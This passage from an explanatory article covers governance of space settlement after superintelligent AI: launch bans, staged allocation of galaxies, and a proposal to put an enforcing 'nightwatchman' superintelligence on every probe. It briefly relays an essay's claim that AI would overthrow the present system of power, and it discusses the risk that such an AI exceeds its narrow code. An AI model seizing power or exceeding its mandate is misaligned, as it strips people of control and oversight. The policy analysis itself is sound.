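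Launch restrictions would be easiest to enforce early on, while a fast launch still needed a huge, visible power supply. A small, slow probe would be easier to hide, but others could send a faster one to reach its destination first. As energy became cheaper, more groups could build fast launchers, and even one successful unauthorized launch might be impossible to reverse.

An expiry date would also risk a rush like the Oklahoma land runs. Everyone would know when departures became legal, so they could build launchers during the ban and all leave the moment it ended. To avoid this, countries would have to use the delay to agree on what would happen afterwards.

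### Agreed shares

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Its space governance supplement discusses dividing distant resources in advance. According to a critical essay, *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, one option would release the resources in stages, with a tenth available immediately, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000 and so on. People could trade their claims, perhaps after a waiting period.

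Agreeing on shares in advance would remove much of the reason to race, because arriving early would not give anyone a larger share. Releasing the shares slowly would also leave room to correct mistakes. But the critic fears that tradable claims would turn today's wealth into permanent control of galaxies. Future people would need the energy in those galaxies to stay alive, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The essay compares this to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse, when many citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few people gained control.

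The critic would forbid people to sell their shares, or leave most resources unallocated for later generations to divide. A reader objected that people could copy themselves to get more in later rounds of allocation. The critic suggested counting all of a person's copies as one owner, which would require everyone to agree on what counts as a copy.

The essay *on owning galaxies* goes further, arguing that human property rights would not survive superintelligent AI. Such rights depend on some person or organisation having the power to enforce them, and according to the essay, AI would overthrow the present system of power. Even if humans kept control of AI, an agreement on Earth would not stop settlers at one star from taking a star that belonged to someone else.

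### Governing distant settlements

Some people doubt that anyone could govern settlements so far away. A speaker on the podcast 80,000 Hours warned that humans will eventually be so dispersed "that you can't coordinate", and suggested setting some rules for all our descendants before then. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that authority once travelled only as fast as a person on foot.

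Spain ruled the Philippines even though a letter and its reply could take more than a year, but its officials there depended on the rest of the empire for soldiers and money. A space settlement with its own star and factories might need nothing from home. If it attacked a neighbouring galaxy, others might not learn of the attack for millions of years, and they would have little reason to spend resources punishing the settlement.

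Forethought therefore proposed in August 2026 that every probe leaving the solar system be required to carry a superintelligent AI, called a nightwatchman, to provide enforcement wherever settlers go. The proposal develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property but does little else.

The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in the settlement. It would enforce a short code that protected property and forbade people to create suffering on a vast scale or do anything that might destroy the universe, such as triggering vacuum decay. This is a speculative change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A probe could leave the settlement only if it carried its own copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against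 wasteful racing. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves. They could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with distant partners, who might not discover cheating for millions of years.

The paper that makes this proposal also raises serious objections to it. A bad code could last indefinitely. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while people could get around one that was too narrow or too easy to change. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could endanger every settlement. Using different designs would avoid that, but would make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

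The AI would also have to watch closely for weapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it, perhaps by monitoring every large factory. Many people would see this as a loss of freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good, though this would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering within a galaxy. Nobody today can give strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole plan without them.

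Updating the code would also be slow. Forethought suggests that people could vote on changes, but collecting votes from galaxies millions of light-years apart would take millions of years. Settlements would also receive the result at different times, and each nightwatchman would have to distinguish a genuine update from a forged one sent by someone seeking control.

The plan also depends on an effective ban on departures until the nightwatchman is ready. If a group launched a slow probe without a nightwatchman, a faster probe carrying one could reach the destination first. If the unguarded probe left at close to the speed of light, others might have only a few years to respond before it was too late to overtake it.
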